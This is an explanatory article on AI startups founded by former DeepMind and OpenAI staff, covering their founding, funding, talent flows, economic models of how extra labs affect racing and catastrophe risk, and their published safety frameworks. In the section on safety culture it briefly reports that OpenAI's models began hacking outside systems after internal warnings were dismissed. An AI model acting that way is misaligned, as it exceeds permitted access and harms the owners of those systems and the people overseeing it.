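# AI companies founded by former lab staff, and their effects on competition and safety culture

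## Who left which lab, what they founded and what became of it

Several of the best-known artificial intelligence (AI) companies began when colleagues resigned from an older one. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The founders of Mistral AI, in Paris, came from Meta and from DeepMind, the London lab that Google bought in 2014. A spin-out is a company whose founders recently left an existing AI lab, with or without that lab's approval. The lab they left is its parent lab. A few spin-outs have become frontier labs, which train general-purpose AI models at or near the best level yet reached. Many of the newest are neolabs, research-first startups that raise very large sums before they have a product or much revenue. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, counts Ineffable Intelligence, Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab, Sakana AI and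 Recursive Superintelligence among the neolabs.

People mainly argue about whether a spin-out adds to racing and whether its founders bring a safety culture with them. Racing means developing faster, or with less care, than a lab would if it had no rivals. A safety culture is the set of habits, rules and powers inside a company that determine whether safety concerns change what it does. Part of that culture is written down in a safety framework, a company's published policy on how it will test its models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. Some frameworks have included a pause commitment, a pledge to stop development or release if a model reaches a stated danger level before safeguards are ready. Judging a spin-out's effect on racing or safety culture requires comparing it with a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened if nobody had founded the company or if a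 given person had not joined it.

Journalists often call the alumni of a successful technology company a "mafia". The word comes from PayPal, whose early staff went on to start or build LinkedIn, YouTube, Palantir and SpaceX. *Fortune* made it popular in 2007 with a photograph of some of them dressed as gangsters. Axios, in *Investing in the "AI mafias"*, traces the pattern to the 1950s, when the "traitorous eight" left Shockley's semiconductor company to start Fairchild, and two of the eight later started Intel. The same article applies the label to the Google researchers who wrote "Attention is all you need", the 2017 paper behind today's language models. Nearly all of them left to start companies, including Cohere, Character AI and Adept. The label is biased towards success, because groups of alumni whose companies failed don't get a name.

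### Two family trees

Most of the spin-outs that people argue about descend from DeepMind or OpenAI. OpenAI was itself partly a reaction to DeepMind. Court proceedings between OpenAI's founders revealed how much Elon Musk feared that DeepMind would dominate the field (Chandler, 2026, *UK and Europe Land 33% of New Startups Founded by DeepMind Alumni*).

| Company | Start | Founders and where they had worked |
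|---|---|---|
| Inflection AI | 2022 | Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan (DeepMind), with the investor Reid Hoffman |
| Mistral AI | 2023 | Arthur Mensch (DeepMind), Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix (Meta) |
| Reflection AI | 2024 | Misha Laskin and Ioannis Antonoglou (DeepMind) |
| Ineffable Intelligence | Incorporated November 2025 | David Silver (DeepMind) |
| Discovery Loop | August 2026 | Jeff Dean, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le (Google and Google DeepMind) |
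| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues (OpenAI) |
| Safe Superintelligence (SSI) | June 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Daniel Levy (OpenAI), Daniel Gross (formerly Apple) |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Public since February 2025 | Mira Murati, with Barret Zoph and Luke Metz among her cofounders (OpenAI) |

The founders who left DeepMind mostly wanted to move faster or work on something else. Suleyman, one of DeepMind's founders, said he wanted people to be able to talk to computers in ordinary language. Mensch told Smith (2023), in *Why top AI talent is leaving Google's DeepMind*, that DeepMind was "not innovative enough", and his company, Mistral, released its own language model within three months. Another founder, speaking anonymously, told Smith that a large listed company is too cautious about releasing anything imperfect.

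Silver's reasons for leaving were more scientific. He had been at DeepMind almost from the start and led much of the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. He is among the firmest believers in reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. In 2025, he argued that language models stay within the limits of what humans already know. He told friends he wanted to return to the "awe and wonder" of the hardest problems, according to a person close to him cited in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026). Two of his former colleagues had already started Reflection AI, also with the stated goal of superintelligence (AI smarter than any human). Discovery Loop, the newest of the group, is a public benefit corporation that aims to build AI able to solve problems in machine learning, science and engineering.

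Disagreement about how to run a lab comes up more often among founders who left OpenAI. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's head of research, has said that the group who left with him to found Anthropic believed that making models bigger would keep making them better, but that size alone would not make them safe. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he denied that OpenAI's deal with Microsoft had driven the group out. He said that arguing with someone else's vision from the inside gets little done, and that it is better to leave with people you trust and show that another way works. Anthropic's founders therefore disagreed with OpenAI about who should be trusted to direct the technology, though they shared its view of the technology itself.

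Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, left in May 2024, six months after he reportedly took part in the failed attempt to remove its chief executive, Sam Altman. His company, SSI, promised at its founding to have "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as Rollet and Davis (2026) recount in *The OpenAI mafia*. Murati, the chief technology officer, said on leaving that she wanted time and space for her own exploration. Her company, Thinking Machines Lab, gives its mission in *Inkling* (2026) as building "AI that extends human will and judgment". It releases models whose weights (the trained numbers that make a model work) anyone can download and adapt.

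### How many people are leaving

The most widely repeated count comes from Evertrace, a data firm that sells leads to investors. After searching company registers, patents and research grants, it reported in May 2026 that 112 DeepMind alumni had founded a startup in the previous 18 months or seemed about to. According to Tech.eu's *DeepMind alumni start dozens of European startups in last 18 months*, 38 of them had started a company with a website and a LinkedIn page. The other 74 had moved into a "stealth" role, which usually means a startup in preparation, though Tech.eu could not confirm this in each case. Chandler overstates the evidence by reporting all 112 as startups already launched, 37 of them founded in the UK and Europe. The 37 are the people on the list who are based there, including those in stealth roles.

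The list also defines alumni broadly. Three of the British founders had been DeepMind interns, one founder had been a consultant, and another had held a DeepMind scholarship. Few of the companies are trying to build frontier models. Evertrace classed about 62% as mainly core AI, with the rest in such fields as health, biotechnology, robotics and finance, and its cofounder Jacob Houlberg told Chandler that this was "not a wave of generic foundation-model startups". Similarly, the 18 startups by OpenAI alumni that Rollet and Davis list include an accounting service and a company that engineers plants to absorb more carbon. Perhaps a dozen companies are relevant to concerns about racing, and the headline number is a poor guide to them.

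The data on movement between labs is better. Zeki Data, a British firm, tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, using public information compiled in August 2026. Nolan (2026) published the results in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. DeepMind hired about 12 such people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about two by the third quarter of 2026. Of those who left in the preceding 12 months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The remaining 40% includes everyone who went to another employer as well as everyone who founded a company, so joining an existing rival was much more common than founding a lab.

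DeepMind is still growing, and its ratio of arrivals to departures can fall because it hires less as well as because more people quit. Zeki's figures for the other companies (22 arrivals per departure at Anthropic, 5.7 at OpenAI, 3 at Meta) are for 2025, not for the same quarter as DeepMind's. The ratios also favour young companies. Anthropic's technical staff has grown by about 152% a year since 2022, against 27% at DeepMind, so Anthropic has few long-serving people to lose. Zeki also left out managers and executives, the people who tend to found labs. The fall at DeepMind is too large for these problems to explain, but the exact gap between DeepMind and Anthropic may be unreliable.

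### Why they leave

The economists Steven Klepper and Peter Thompson offered a general theory of such departures in *Disagreements and Intra-industry Spinoffs* (2010), with older industries such as cars and semiconductors in mind. They argued that the people who run a firm each have partial information about which direction will pay off, and they reach different conclusions, but the firm can follow only one plan. Most dissenters put up with it. Someone leaves when their own estimate differs enough from the firm's that a new company seems worth the cost and risk of starting it. This theory doesn't require anyone to steal or behave badly. A simpler, competing explanation is that an employee comes across something valuable and leaves to keep the profits.

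If Klepper and Thompson are right, departures should cluster after a lab's leaders change direction, and the founders should do what the lab had declined to do.

Former DeepMind staff founded more companies around the time the lab's priorities changed. In April 2023 Google announced that it would merge DeepMind with its other AI group, Google Brain, and it focused the combined lab on Gemini, its competitor to ChatGPT. Smith, using LinkedIn profiles, counted 16 new ventures by former DeepMind staff in the 12 months to November 2023, up from seven the year before. Sid Jayakumar, who spent seven years at DeepMind before founding Finster AI, said that researchers hired to do near-academic work felt that "what we were hired to do is no longer the priority", though he thought Google was right to change course. In 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had also introduced a tougher internal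 review of papers and a six-month embargo on some generative AI work. Tom Hurd, Zeki's founder, told Nolan that DeepMind's staff flows worsened at the same time as the rules tightened.

In the months after ChatGPT's release, however, investors also began offering AI researchers almost any sum they asked for, and in 2023 recruiters were telling DeepMind staff that they could easily get them $700,000 or $800,000 a year. Either disagreement or money could explain a rise in departures after 2022, and sixteen against seven is a small sample in any case.

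The companies the founders went on to build are a better test of the theory, which fits some well and others badly. Ineffable Intelligence fits nearly perfectly, since DeepMind concentrated on a language model and Silver left to pursue the approach he thinks will overtake language models. Anthropic fits if a disagreement about leadership and safety counts as a disagreement about strategy, which it probably should. Mistral fits less well because Mensch wanted to move faster but did the same kind of work as everyone else.

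Discovery Loop does not fit the theory well. Alphabet, Google's owner, invested in its $1.2 billion seed round, which closed on December 2, 2026, according to Reuters in *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop* (2026). Google Ventures had also led a $500 million round in April for Recursive Superintelligence, whose team includes a former DeepMind principal scientist. A parent company that thought its dissenters were simply wrong would not usually pay for a stake in their company. Alphabet may be hedging, or the disagreement may have been more about where to do the work than about whether it was worth doing.

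Disagreement alone is an even weaker explanation for the people who came back. In January 2026 Zoph, Metz and Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team, returned from Thinking Machines Lab to OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) quotes a former OpenAI researcher in touch with the company's staff, who said the departures had "more to do with money than otherwise". This single anonymous source also mentioned frustration at Thinking Machines over the lack of a clear product direction, so there may have been a new disagreement inside the spin-out. On the whole, disagreement seems to explain what founders choose to build much better than it explains when they leave or whether they stay.

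### What became of the companies

Anthropic is by far the most successful company in the table. In early 2026 it raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion, and Rollet and Davis were already calling it OpenAI's biggest rival. It went public on November 19, 2026, in the largest initial offering on record, about $81 billion, and the first day's trading valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, as the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). More of DeepMind's departing researchers now go to Anthropic than anywhere else. An investor or recruit who treats Anthropic as the typical result of leaving a lab is generalizing from the luckiest case.

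Larger companies absorbed others through reverse acqui-hires, a kind of deal that hardly existed before 2024, in which a large company hires a startup's leaders and licenses its technology without buying the company. Microsoft did this in March 2024 with Inflection AI, which had raised $1.3 billion less than a year earlier. Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of the staff, reportedly paid about $650 million, chiefly for a licence, and put Suleyman in charge of its consumer AI. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and switched to selling AI to businesses. Amazon made similar deals that year with Adept, whose cofounder David Luan had been OpenAI's vice-president of engineering, and with the robotics company Covariant, where it hired all three founders and about a quarter of the staff. Some observers saw these deals as a way to avoid merger law. In September 2024 the British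 competition authority decided that Microsoft's arrangement with Inflection counted as a merger, but cleared it.

Thinking Machines Lab and SSI stayed independent but lost founders to bigger labs. Gross left SSI in June 2025, and Meta hired him. Andrew Tulloch, a cofounder of Thinking Machines, went to Meta later that year, a few months after the company raised about $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation. The three departures to OpenAI followed in January, and the two companies gave conflicting accounts of how Zoph's job had ended. Kahn and Goldman suggest several reasons neolabs struggle to keep people. They cannot match the cash that Meta or Google pays. Their shares are riskier than those of a company that is public or about to be. They queue for chips behind much larger customers. Researchers used to seeing their work released can also get restless at a company with nothing to release.

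Both companies have survived the loss of founders. Thinking Machines released its first model, Inkling, in July 2026 and admitted that it was not the best available (Constantin, *Thinking Machines Inkling*, 2026). Its successor, Inkling 2 Small, followed on November 6. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026) that it was set to become the top open-weight model from outside China on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's ranking, with a score of 31 against 13 for the earlier Inkling-Small.

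Investors also seem unworried. *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* (The Information) put the company's valuation in new funding talks at $40 billion or more. *Nvidia would fund half of Thinking Machines Lab's raise* (Dina, 2026) put the size of the round at $5 billion to $6 billion, about half of it from the chipmaker Nvidia. The company was still preparing the round in early November, when *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* (Стаценко, 2026) reported that a third of the team had left.

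SSI has had no more trouble raising money, though it has even less to show. In July 2026 Nvidia took a stake in the company, which SSI says will let it increase its computing power tenfold within a year (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*). Press reports put the stake at $5 billion. At the time SSI had no product or revenue, and 33 people were listed on LinkedIn as working there, according to 智东西 (2026, *Ilya获黄仁勋重金押注！10倍算力供给，50亿美金投资在路上了？*). In late August Globes reported that a first model might be close (2026, *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model*).

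The DeepMind neolabs of 2026 have shown few results so far. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of about $5 billion, the largest seed round in European history. By September it had added six people with the title of cofounder, four of them from DeepMind. Discovery Loop has 43 people and has begun sharing early results with a small group of companies. It says it has run more than 5,000 automated loops in which AI agents work on improving its own models and infrastructure.

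Reflection AI is older and slightly further along. When it unveiled its first model, Beam, on October 5, 2026, it already had agreements with several US government agencies and computing deals worth billions (Forlini, 2026, *Reflection AI unveils its first open model, Beam*). *Reflection AI unveils an open-source Western answer to Chinese labs* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) describes the intended customers as Western companies and governments that cannot or will not use Chinese models. The only recent valuation, $25 billion, deserves less trust than the other figures because it comes from a minor outlet (Prior, 2026, *$25 Billion Reflection AI, Backed By Nvidia*).

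Mistral's outcome differs from all of these. It remains independent and had raised $3.1 billion by May 2026, but it has not caught up with the leading American labs. Zeki found that Mistral and Anthropic had gained most from DeepMind's shrinking share of technical hiring in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Mistral's result is less dramatic than the others, and perhaps the one a founder with a solid business plan should expect.

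## Estimating whether a new lab speeds up the race

A spin-out adds a competitor to the race only if it tries to build general-purpose models at or near the frontier. If former DeepMind researchers start a company to design drugs, they compete with other drug companies. They take some talent from DeepMind and may become customers of a frontier lab, but they don't pressure frontier labs to move faster. Most of the companies on Evertrace's list of DeepMind alumni are like this.

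Some companies are harder to classify. Ineffable Intelligence doesn't plan to compete on language models, but it wants to overtake them, so the frontier labs would have to respond if it began to succeed. To judge whether a company is in the race, it is probably better to ask whether the frontier labs would change their plans because of it than to look at what it sells today. Economists and philosophers have built several models of how adding a company that meets this test affects the race, with conflicting results.

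### Why more labs could mean more danger

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race very simply. Each team has some level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. All teams feel the same enmity, *e*, towards each other, ranging from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster).

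If no team knows its own skill or any other team's, the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is larger than *en*. *n* is the number of teams, *e* is the enmity between them, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1 and enmity is at its maximum of 1, two teams face a 50% chance of disaster and five teams an 80% chance. If enmity is only 0.5, the chance drops to zero for two teams and 60% for five. A spin-out adds a team, and it may also add enmity if the founders left after a quarrel. Armstrong and his coauthors suggested encouraging teams to merge, which is roughly the opposite of founding a spin-out.

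They also found an exception, where extra teams make a disaster less likely if each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', and skill matters enough. In that case only weak teams take the risk, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) adds a limited supply of resources to the race. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Firms divide their resources between reaching AGI sooner and making it safe. When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, a larger share goes to speed, and the result is more likely to be catastrophic. Beyond a critical number of firms, even winning has negative expected value. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that firms keep racing anyway because a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or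 not it took part, so it may as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a method from the theory of investment under uncertainty and also finds conditions in which firms rush ahead at an expected loss.

A fixed pool is a reasonable assumption for advanced chips and senior researchers over a year or two, but less so for money, because someone who backs SSI might not otherwise have backed OpenAI. In the same model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it lowers the risk when there are few firms and raises it when there are many. A spin-out that brings new money into a crowded field therefore looks worse than one that brings it into a field of two.

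### What one more lab does to the numbers

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) calculated the effect of each additional lab. His model covers a "takeoff" period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. A slower lab arrives later but gives safety research more time. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them.

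The model turns on how much safer one more month of delay must make things before a lab will accept it. Gan calls this amount the hurdle. He measures it in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly rate of catastrophe added up over the whole period. For a racing lab the hurdle is:

Nr + κ(N−1)Π/(Π+NB)

N is the number of labs with their own frontier models. The monthly discount rate, r, is the share of its value a payoff loses by coming a month later, and Gan sets it at 0.25%. Π is the prize for commercial leadership, and B is what each lab is worth whether or not it wins. Gan assumes that Π is three times B. κ measures how much a head start helps. Gan sets it at 0.075, so a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5.

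The formula comes from comparing what a lab gains and loses by arriving a month earlier. The lab gains r from getting its payoff sooner and κ(N−1)Π/(N(Π+NB)) from better odds of winning. But it counts only its own share of the extra danger, which is one Nth of the total. It will therefore wait only if the hazard saved by waiting is at least N times the combined gain, and this amount is the hurdle.

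With three labs, the first part is 3 × 0.25%, or 0.75%, and the second is 0.075 × 2 × 3/(3+3), or 7.5%, for a total of about 8.3% a month. If a common rule slowed every lab equally, no lab could gain a lead, and the hurdle would be only 0.25%.

| Labs | Discounting and shared hazard (Nr) | Contest for the prize | Hurdle, % a month | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
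|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

These inputs are illustrative, and the probabilities are not forecasts. The 75% for three labs is an input that Gan took, along with the 18 months, from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan then chose κ so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research. Starting from 25% instead of 75% lowers the three-lab hurdle from 8.3% to 1.7%.

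The differences between the rows are more informative than the risk levels themselves. A third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk, and a fourth adds six. A fifth adds nothing, because four labs already spend everything on capability research except the 5% that the model reserves for safety. If this is roughly right, Anthropic's founding in 2021, when OpenAI and DeepMind were the main contenders, mattered more than founding another frontier lab would now.

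The value of a head start also matters. If it were halved, three labs would face a 49% risk, slightly less than two labs face in the table. Head starts are worth less when customers can easily switch to a better model, so easy switching may reduce racing about as much as having one fewer lab.

### When an extra lab makes less difference, or helps

The table depends on what Gan holds fixed. His main version keeps the industry's total hazard constant at any given speed, however many labs there are, so a new lab adds no danger of its own and matters only because each lab takes into account a smaller share of the total. When he instead fixes the hazard of each lab, the formula gives a hurdle of 7.5% for two labs, 8.3% for three, 8.0% for four and 7.5% for five.

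In this version, a fourth lab makes the others slightly more cautious, but total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated, up to five labs, because one more lab could cause a catastrophe. If none of the labs slowed down, going from three to four would raise the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 84%. Their extra caution offsets part of that increase.

Polborn (2025), one of the economists behind the fixed-pool model, had earlier reached almost the opposite conclusion about how the number of companies affects the danger. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* models companies choosing how tightly to restrict a technology that becomes catastrophic beyond some unknown point. In this model, a lone developer is fairly careful, adding a second creates the danger, and any further developers reduce it.

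Only the least restricted product can trigger the catastrophe, so a company thinking of loosening its restrictions beyond everyone else's has to count all of the extra danger, however many rivals it has. The benefit of loosening them shrinks as rivals multiply, because a small advantage is less likely to decide who wins. In Polborn's formula, the benefit is proportional to (N−1)/N², where N is the number of companies. This is 1/4 for two companies, 2/9 for three and 3/16 for four.

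Polborn's condition implies that a third player reduces recklessness only if the most reckless player would gain less by winning than it would lose in a catastrophe, both measured against surviving as a loser. Founders who think a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as extinction don't meet this condition. The most reckless player alone determines how much restraint is possible, a result that may be more useful for judging a particular company. In this model, a cautious newcomer changes little, but one more willing to gamble than anyone else can make all the players more reckless.

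Fudenberg and Koh (*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, 2026) are more optimistic about rivalry between two firms. In their model, danger depends on how far the leading firm is ahead of safety research, so a lab that is well behind adds none directly. When the risk of disaster is high enough, two purely self-interested firms can hold back without any agreement. When it is low they race, and in between either outcome is possible. Restraint becomes harder if firms can hide their progress, because a firm that stops holding back can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This is a reason to worry about a secretive spin-out even if it has released nothing.

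Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition between two existing firms can also lead to too little "entry", by which they mean releasing a product early. Each firm may wait for the other to release first so that it can learn whether the technology is safe. This is not an argument for founding more labs, because the model is about when existing firms release products. The model also produces the familiar race to release too soon, which becomes more likely when being first is valuable and when the two technologies are similar. Spin-outs often take the parent lab's methods with them, so a close copy may be worse in this respect than a company like Ineffable that tries something different.

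Several spin-outs, including Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab, publish model weights. In Gan's model, labs would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published every capability finding immediately, because none could get ahead. Releasing a finished model's weights discloses much less. The developer keeps its lead until the release and can keep its methods private. Foreign rivals can also use what it publishes.

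### Three episodes from the record

OpenAI's founders reasoned much as the firms do in the fixed-pool model. Altman wrote to Musk in 2015 that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. The next year Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He used the phrase "counterweight to Google" in an email arguing that OpenAI should become part of Tesla, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for profit business* (2024). Business Insider reported an email in which Altman said DeepMind was planning counteroffers to the people OpenAI was recruiting.

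These emails are strong evidence of motive, because the founders wrote them privately at the time. Some came out through the lawsuit between Musk and Altman, and OpenAI published others in its own defence, so the selection may be slanted. The emails are much weaker evidence about speed, because nothing in them establishes that DeepMind's research went faster because OpenAI existed.

The launch of ChatGPT is better evidence that a spin-out can lead its parent lab to release products sooner. The *New York Times* published an early account in February 2023, which Khaleej Times ran as *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race*. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4 in early 2023 along with a few chatbots, but some executives began to worry that rivals would release chatbots first. In mid-November 2022 they gave staff two weeks to release one using an older model, and ChatGPT appeared thirteen days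 later. The article relied on three people with inside knowledge and did not name the rivals. It also mentioned another motive, which was to collect feedback for improving GPT-4.

Reuters later named Anthropic in an account that appears in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs OpenAI long running feud shaping the future of AI*. Four people told Reuters that OpenAI had considered launching a chat assistant with GPT-4 in March 2023. Rumours of Anthropic's project then prompted Altman to demand a chatbot as soon as possible.

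*Forbes* had explained the decision differently. It reported, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), that OpenAI had shelved the chatbot to work on more specialized products, then returned to it after those failed to catch on internally and tools like the image generator Stable Diffusion were causing a stir in the field.

All of these explanations could be true. The claim that fear of rivals mattered is fairly well supported, since two news organizations with inside sources reported it, but the evidence for Anthropic's role comes from Reuters' anonymous sources. If they are right, Anthropic brought the launch forward by up to four months. GPT-4 was already nearly finished, so the rush changed a product's release date more than the pace of research. The launch still affected the race, because Google responded by declaring a "code red" and fast-tracking its own AI products, though it would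 presumably have done something similar after a launch in March.

Anthropic, meanwhile, says it trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety* also expresses some preference for slower progress, while arguing that the company must prepare for the future it expects. This is Anthropic's own account of its motives, and as a young company it may also have had commercial or technical reasons to wait. Even so, ChatGPT's success soon showed that Anthropic had given up a valuable chance to launch first.

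The delay doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI. If Reuters' sources are right, a rumour about the unreleased project was enough to make it hurry. Bueno de Mesquita and his coauthors find that one firm's caution can slow its rivals, but only if the firm commits to it convincingly. Rivals can't rely on a private decision to wait. In Gan's model, even when one of three labs almost stops capability research, the other two only cut theirs from 50% to 35% of computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, whereas it would fall to 6% if all three slowed equally. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 sets no limit on speed, so in his model it leaves the hurdle unchanged.

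Anthropic's restraint also didn't last. In a forum discussion of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a commenter recalled an employee saying that the company wanted its capabilities to be near the frontier but not at it, to avoid accelerating the race. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum argues in *What could be more topical on the EAF* that Anthropic's leaders gave investors and staff the same impression, then released models that advanced the frontier without acknowledging a change of policy. By September 2026, Karpf (2026) described Anthropic as winning the race in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*.

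Supporters answer that a careful company has to be near the front to influence the others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says Anthropic set out to create a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety, and that declining to develop the technology could leave it to authoritarian powers. In the same essay, he calls for slower progress in capabilities and says commercial incentives can spur a race to the bottom. His argument for a safer competitor may still be right, but the competitor's benefits have to be weighed against how much it speeds up the race.

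### What the models leave out

None of these models accounts for researchers moving from one lab to another. When senior researchers leave, the parent lab loses their experience, and the founders spend months hiring, raising money and waiting for chips. Thinking Machines took well over a year to release its first model. During that time, the same researchers might have advanced the frontier faster at OpenAI. This delay could offset some or all of the effect of an extra competitor, at least for a year or two. The offset is smaller if the parent can easily replace the people it lost. The spin-out may also speed up the race by spreading techniques that only the parent had known.

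The number of competitors can also fall again. Microsoft's deal with Inflection removed an independent competitor, as a merger would in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, but it also gave Microsoft an experienced team. A spin-out that ends this way may have added a competitor for only a year or two.

Large companies also fund many of the labs that compete with them. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by the end of 2024 while developing its own models. Google has also invested billions in Anthropic, and its parent company, Alphabet, backed Discovery Loop. An investor that owns part of a rival loses less when the rival wins, so its enmity should be lower and it has less reason to rush. This doesn't apply to the spin-out, which usually owns no part of the investor and still gains by beating it. The money also buys the spin-out computing power, without which it might never reach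 the frontier. Nvidia, by contrast, sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, so funding SSI and Thinking Machines creates customers, and it gains from having more racers whoever wins.

A rough estimate can start with the company's chance of reaching the frontier. Suppose three labs are already there and a new one has a one-in-ten chance of joining them. In Gan's main version, a fourth lab adds six percentage points of risk, so founding this one adds about 0.6 points. If there is a 50% chance that the same investors would otherwise have backed an equally capable rival, the figure falls to 0.3, and any slowdown at the parent lab reduces it further. If the founders are more willing to gamble than anyone now in the race, Polborn's model suggests that the true figure could be much higher. The 0.6 is no more reliable than Gan's inputs, but a prospective founder or employee can investigate the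 company's chance of reaching the frontier and where the money would otherwise be likely to go.

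## Checking whether a new lab carries safety practice with it

Outsiders can't see a company's safety culture directly, but they can check for what it should produce: a published safety framework, test results for each model, safety staff, someone with the power to halt a release, and rules that protect employees who report problems.

A company can formally adopt any of these with little effect in practice. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its Grok 4 model without the usual testing report, despite having promised to share its results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes similar gaps at older labs. OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and it is unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment without the executives' agreement.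 Meta has a reasonable whistleblowing policy, but it has also enforced an agreement that bars someone from criticizing it.

A company's actions when safety gets in the way of a launch are better evidence than its documents, though a single episode can mislead. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) recounts a *New York Times* report from the next day that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. A lab that has never released a model has no such record, so it can be judged only by its founders' background and what they have written.

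### What founders bring from the parent lab

Research on law firms suggests that founders bring their old employer's habits with them. In *Organizational Genealogies and the Persistence of Gender Inequality*, Phillips (2005) studied new law firms in Silicon Valley. Founders were more likely to promote women if women had long held leading positions at their previous firm, and less likely if women had long been subordinates there.

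Phillips proposed that founders copy the parent firm's routines and keep the beliefs they formed by working with women as leaders or as juniors. Copying can have unintended effects. A firm with generous maternity leave may attract women but then not promote those who take it, and a founder who copies the policy because it seems progressive may also reproduce the poor promotion record. Similarly, a spin-out could copy its parent's safety framework along with the executives' power to ignore it.

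The effect was stronger for founders who had held junior posts and for those who organized work as their old firm had. Most of the well-known AI founders were senior, so they may copy less from their old labs. Some left because they disliked some of the parent lab's practices, and they would presumably change those practices first.

The early spin-outs also had no written framework to copy. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, after Inflection and Mistral were founded. But Sutskever, Murati and Silver all left labs that had a framework, so their companies are a better test of whether people who worked under a written policy take it with them.

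The table relies mainly on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. The Seoul pledge, which companies first made at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, is a promise to publish a framework.

| Company | Made the Seoul pledge | Public safety framework | Date of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes, now at version 3.4 | July 2026 |
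| Mistral AI | Yes | None | June 2026 |
| Inflection AI | Yes | None | December 2025 |
| Reflection AI | No | Not on METR's list | December 2025 |
| Safe Superintelligence | No | Not on METR's list | December 2025 |
| Thinking Machines Lab | No | Not on METR's list | December 2025 |
| Ineffable Intelligence | No | Not on METR's list | December 2025 |

The last four rows are weak evidence. METR's list is built around the Seoul pledge, so it may omit policies from companies that never made the pledge. Thinking Machines and Reflection released their first models in 2026, after the date of the list, and may have published safety documents with them. The blanks for Mistral and Inflection are stronger evidence, because both companies had promised a framework.

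The Future of Life Institute's index covers much more than frameworks. The institute used 37 indicators to gather evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. Seven outside reviewers then graded the companies on a scale where 4.0 is an A. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01, Meta 1.32 and xAI 0.65. Mistral came last with 0.33.

Anthropic came first, scoring slightly higher than its parent lab, and Mistral came last. Mistral has two parent labs, DeepMind and Meta, so it is harder to tell what it inherited from each, but it scored far below both. Two companies are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that a founder's old employer is not a reliable guide to a new lab's safety.

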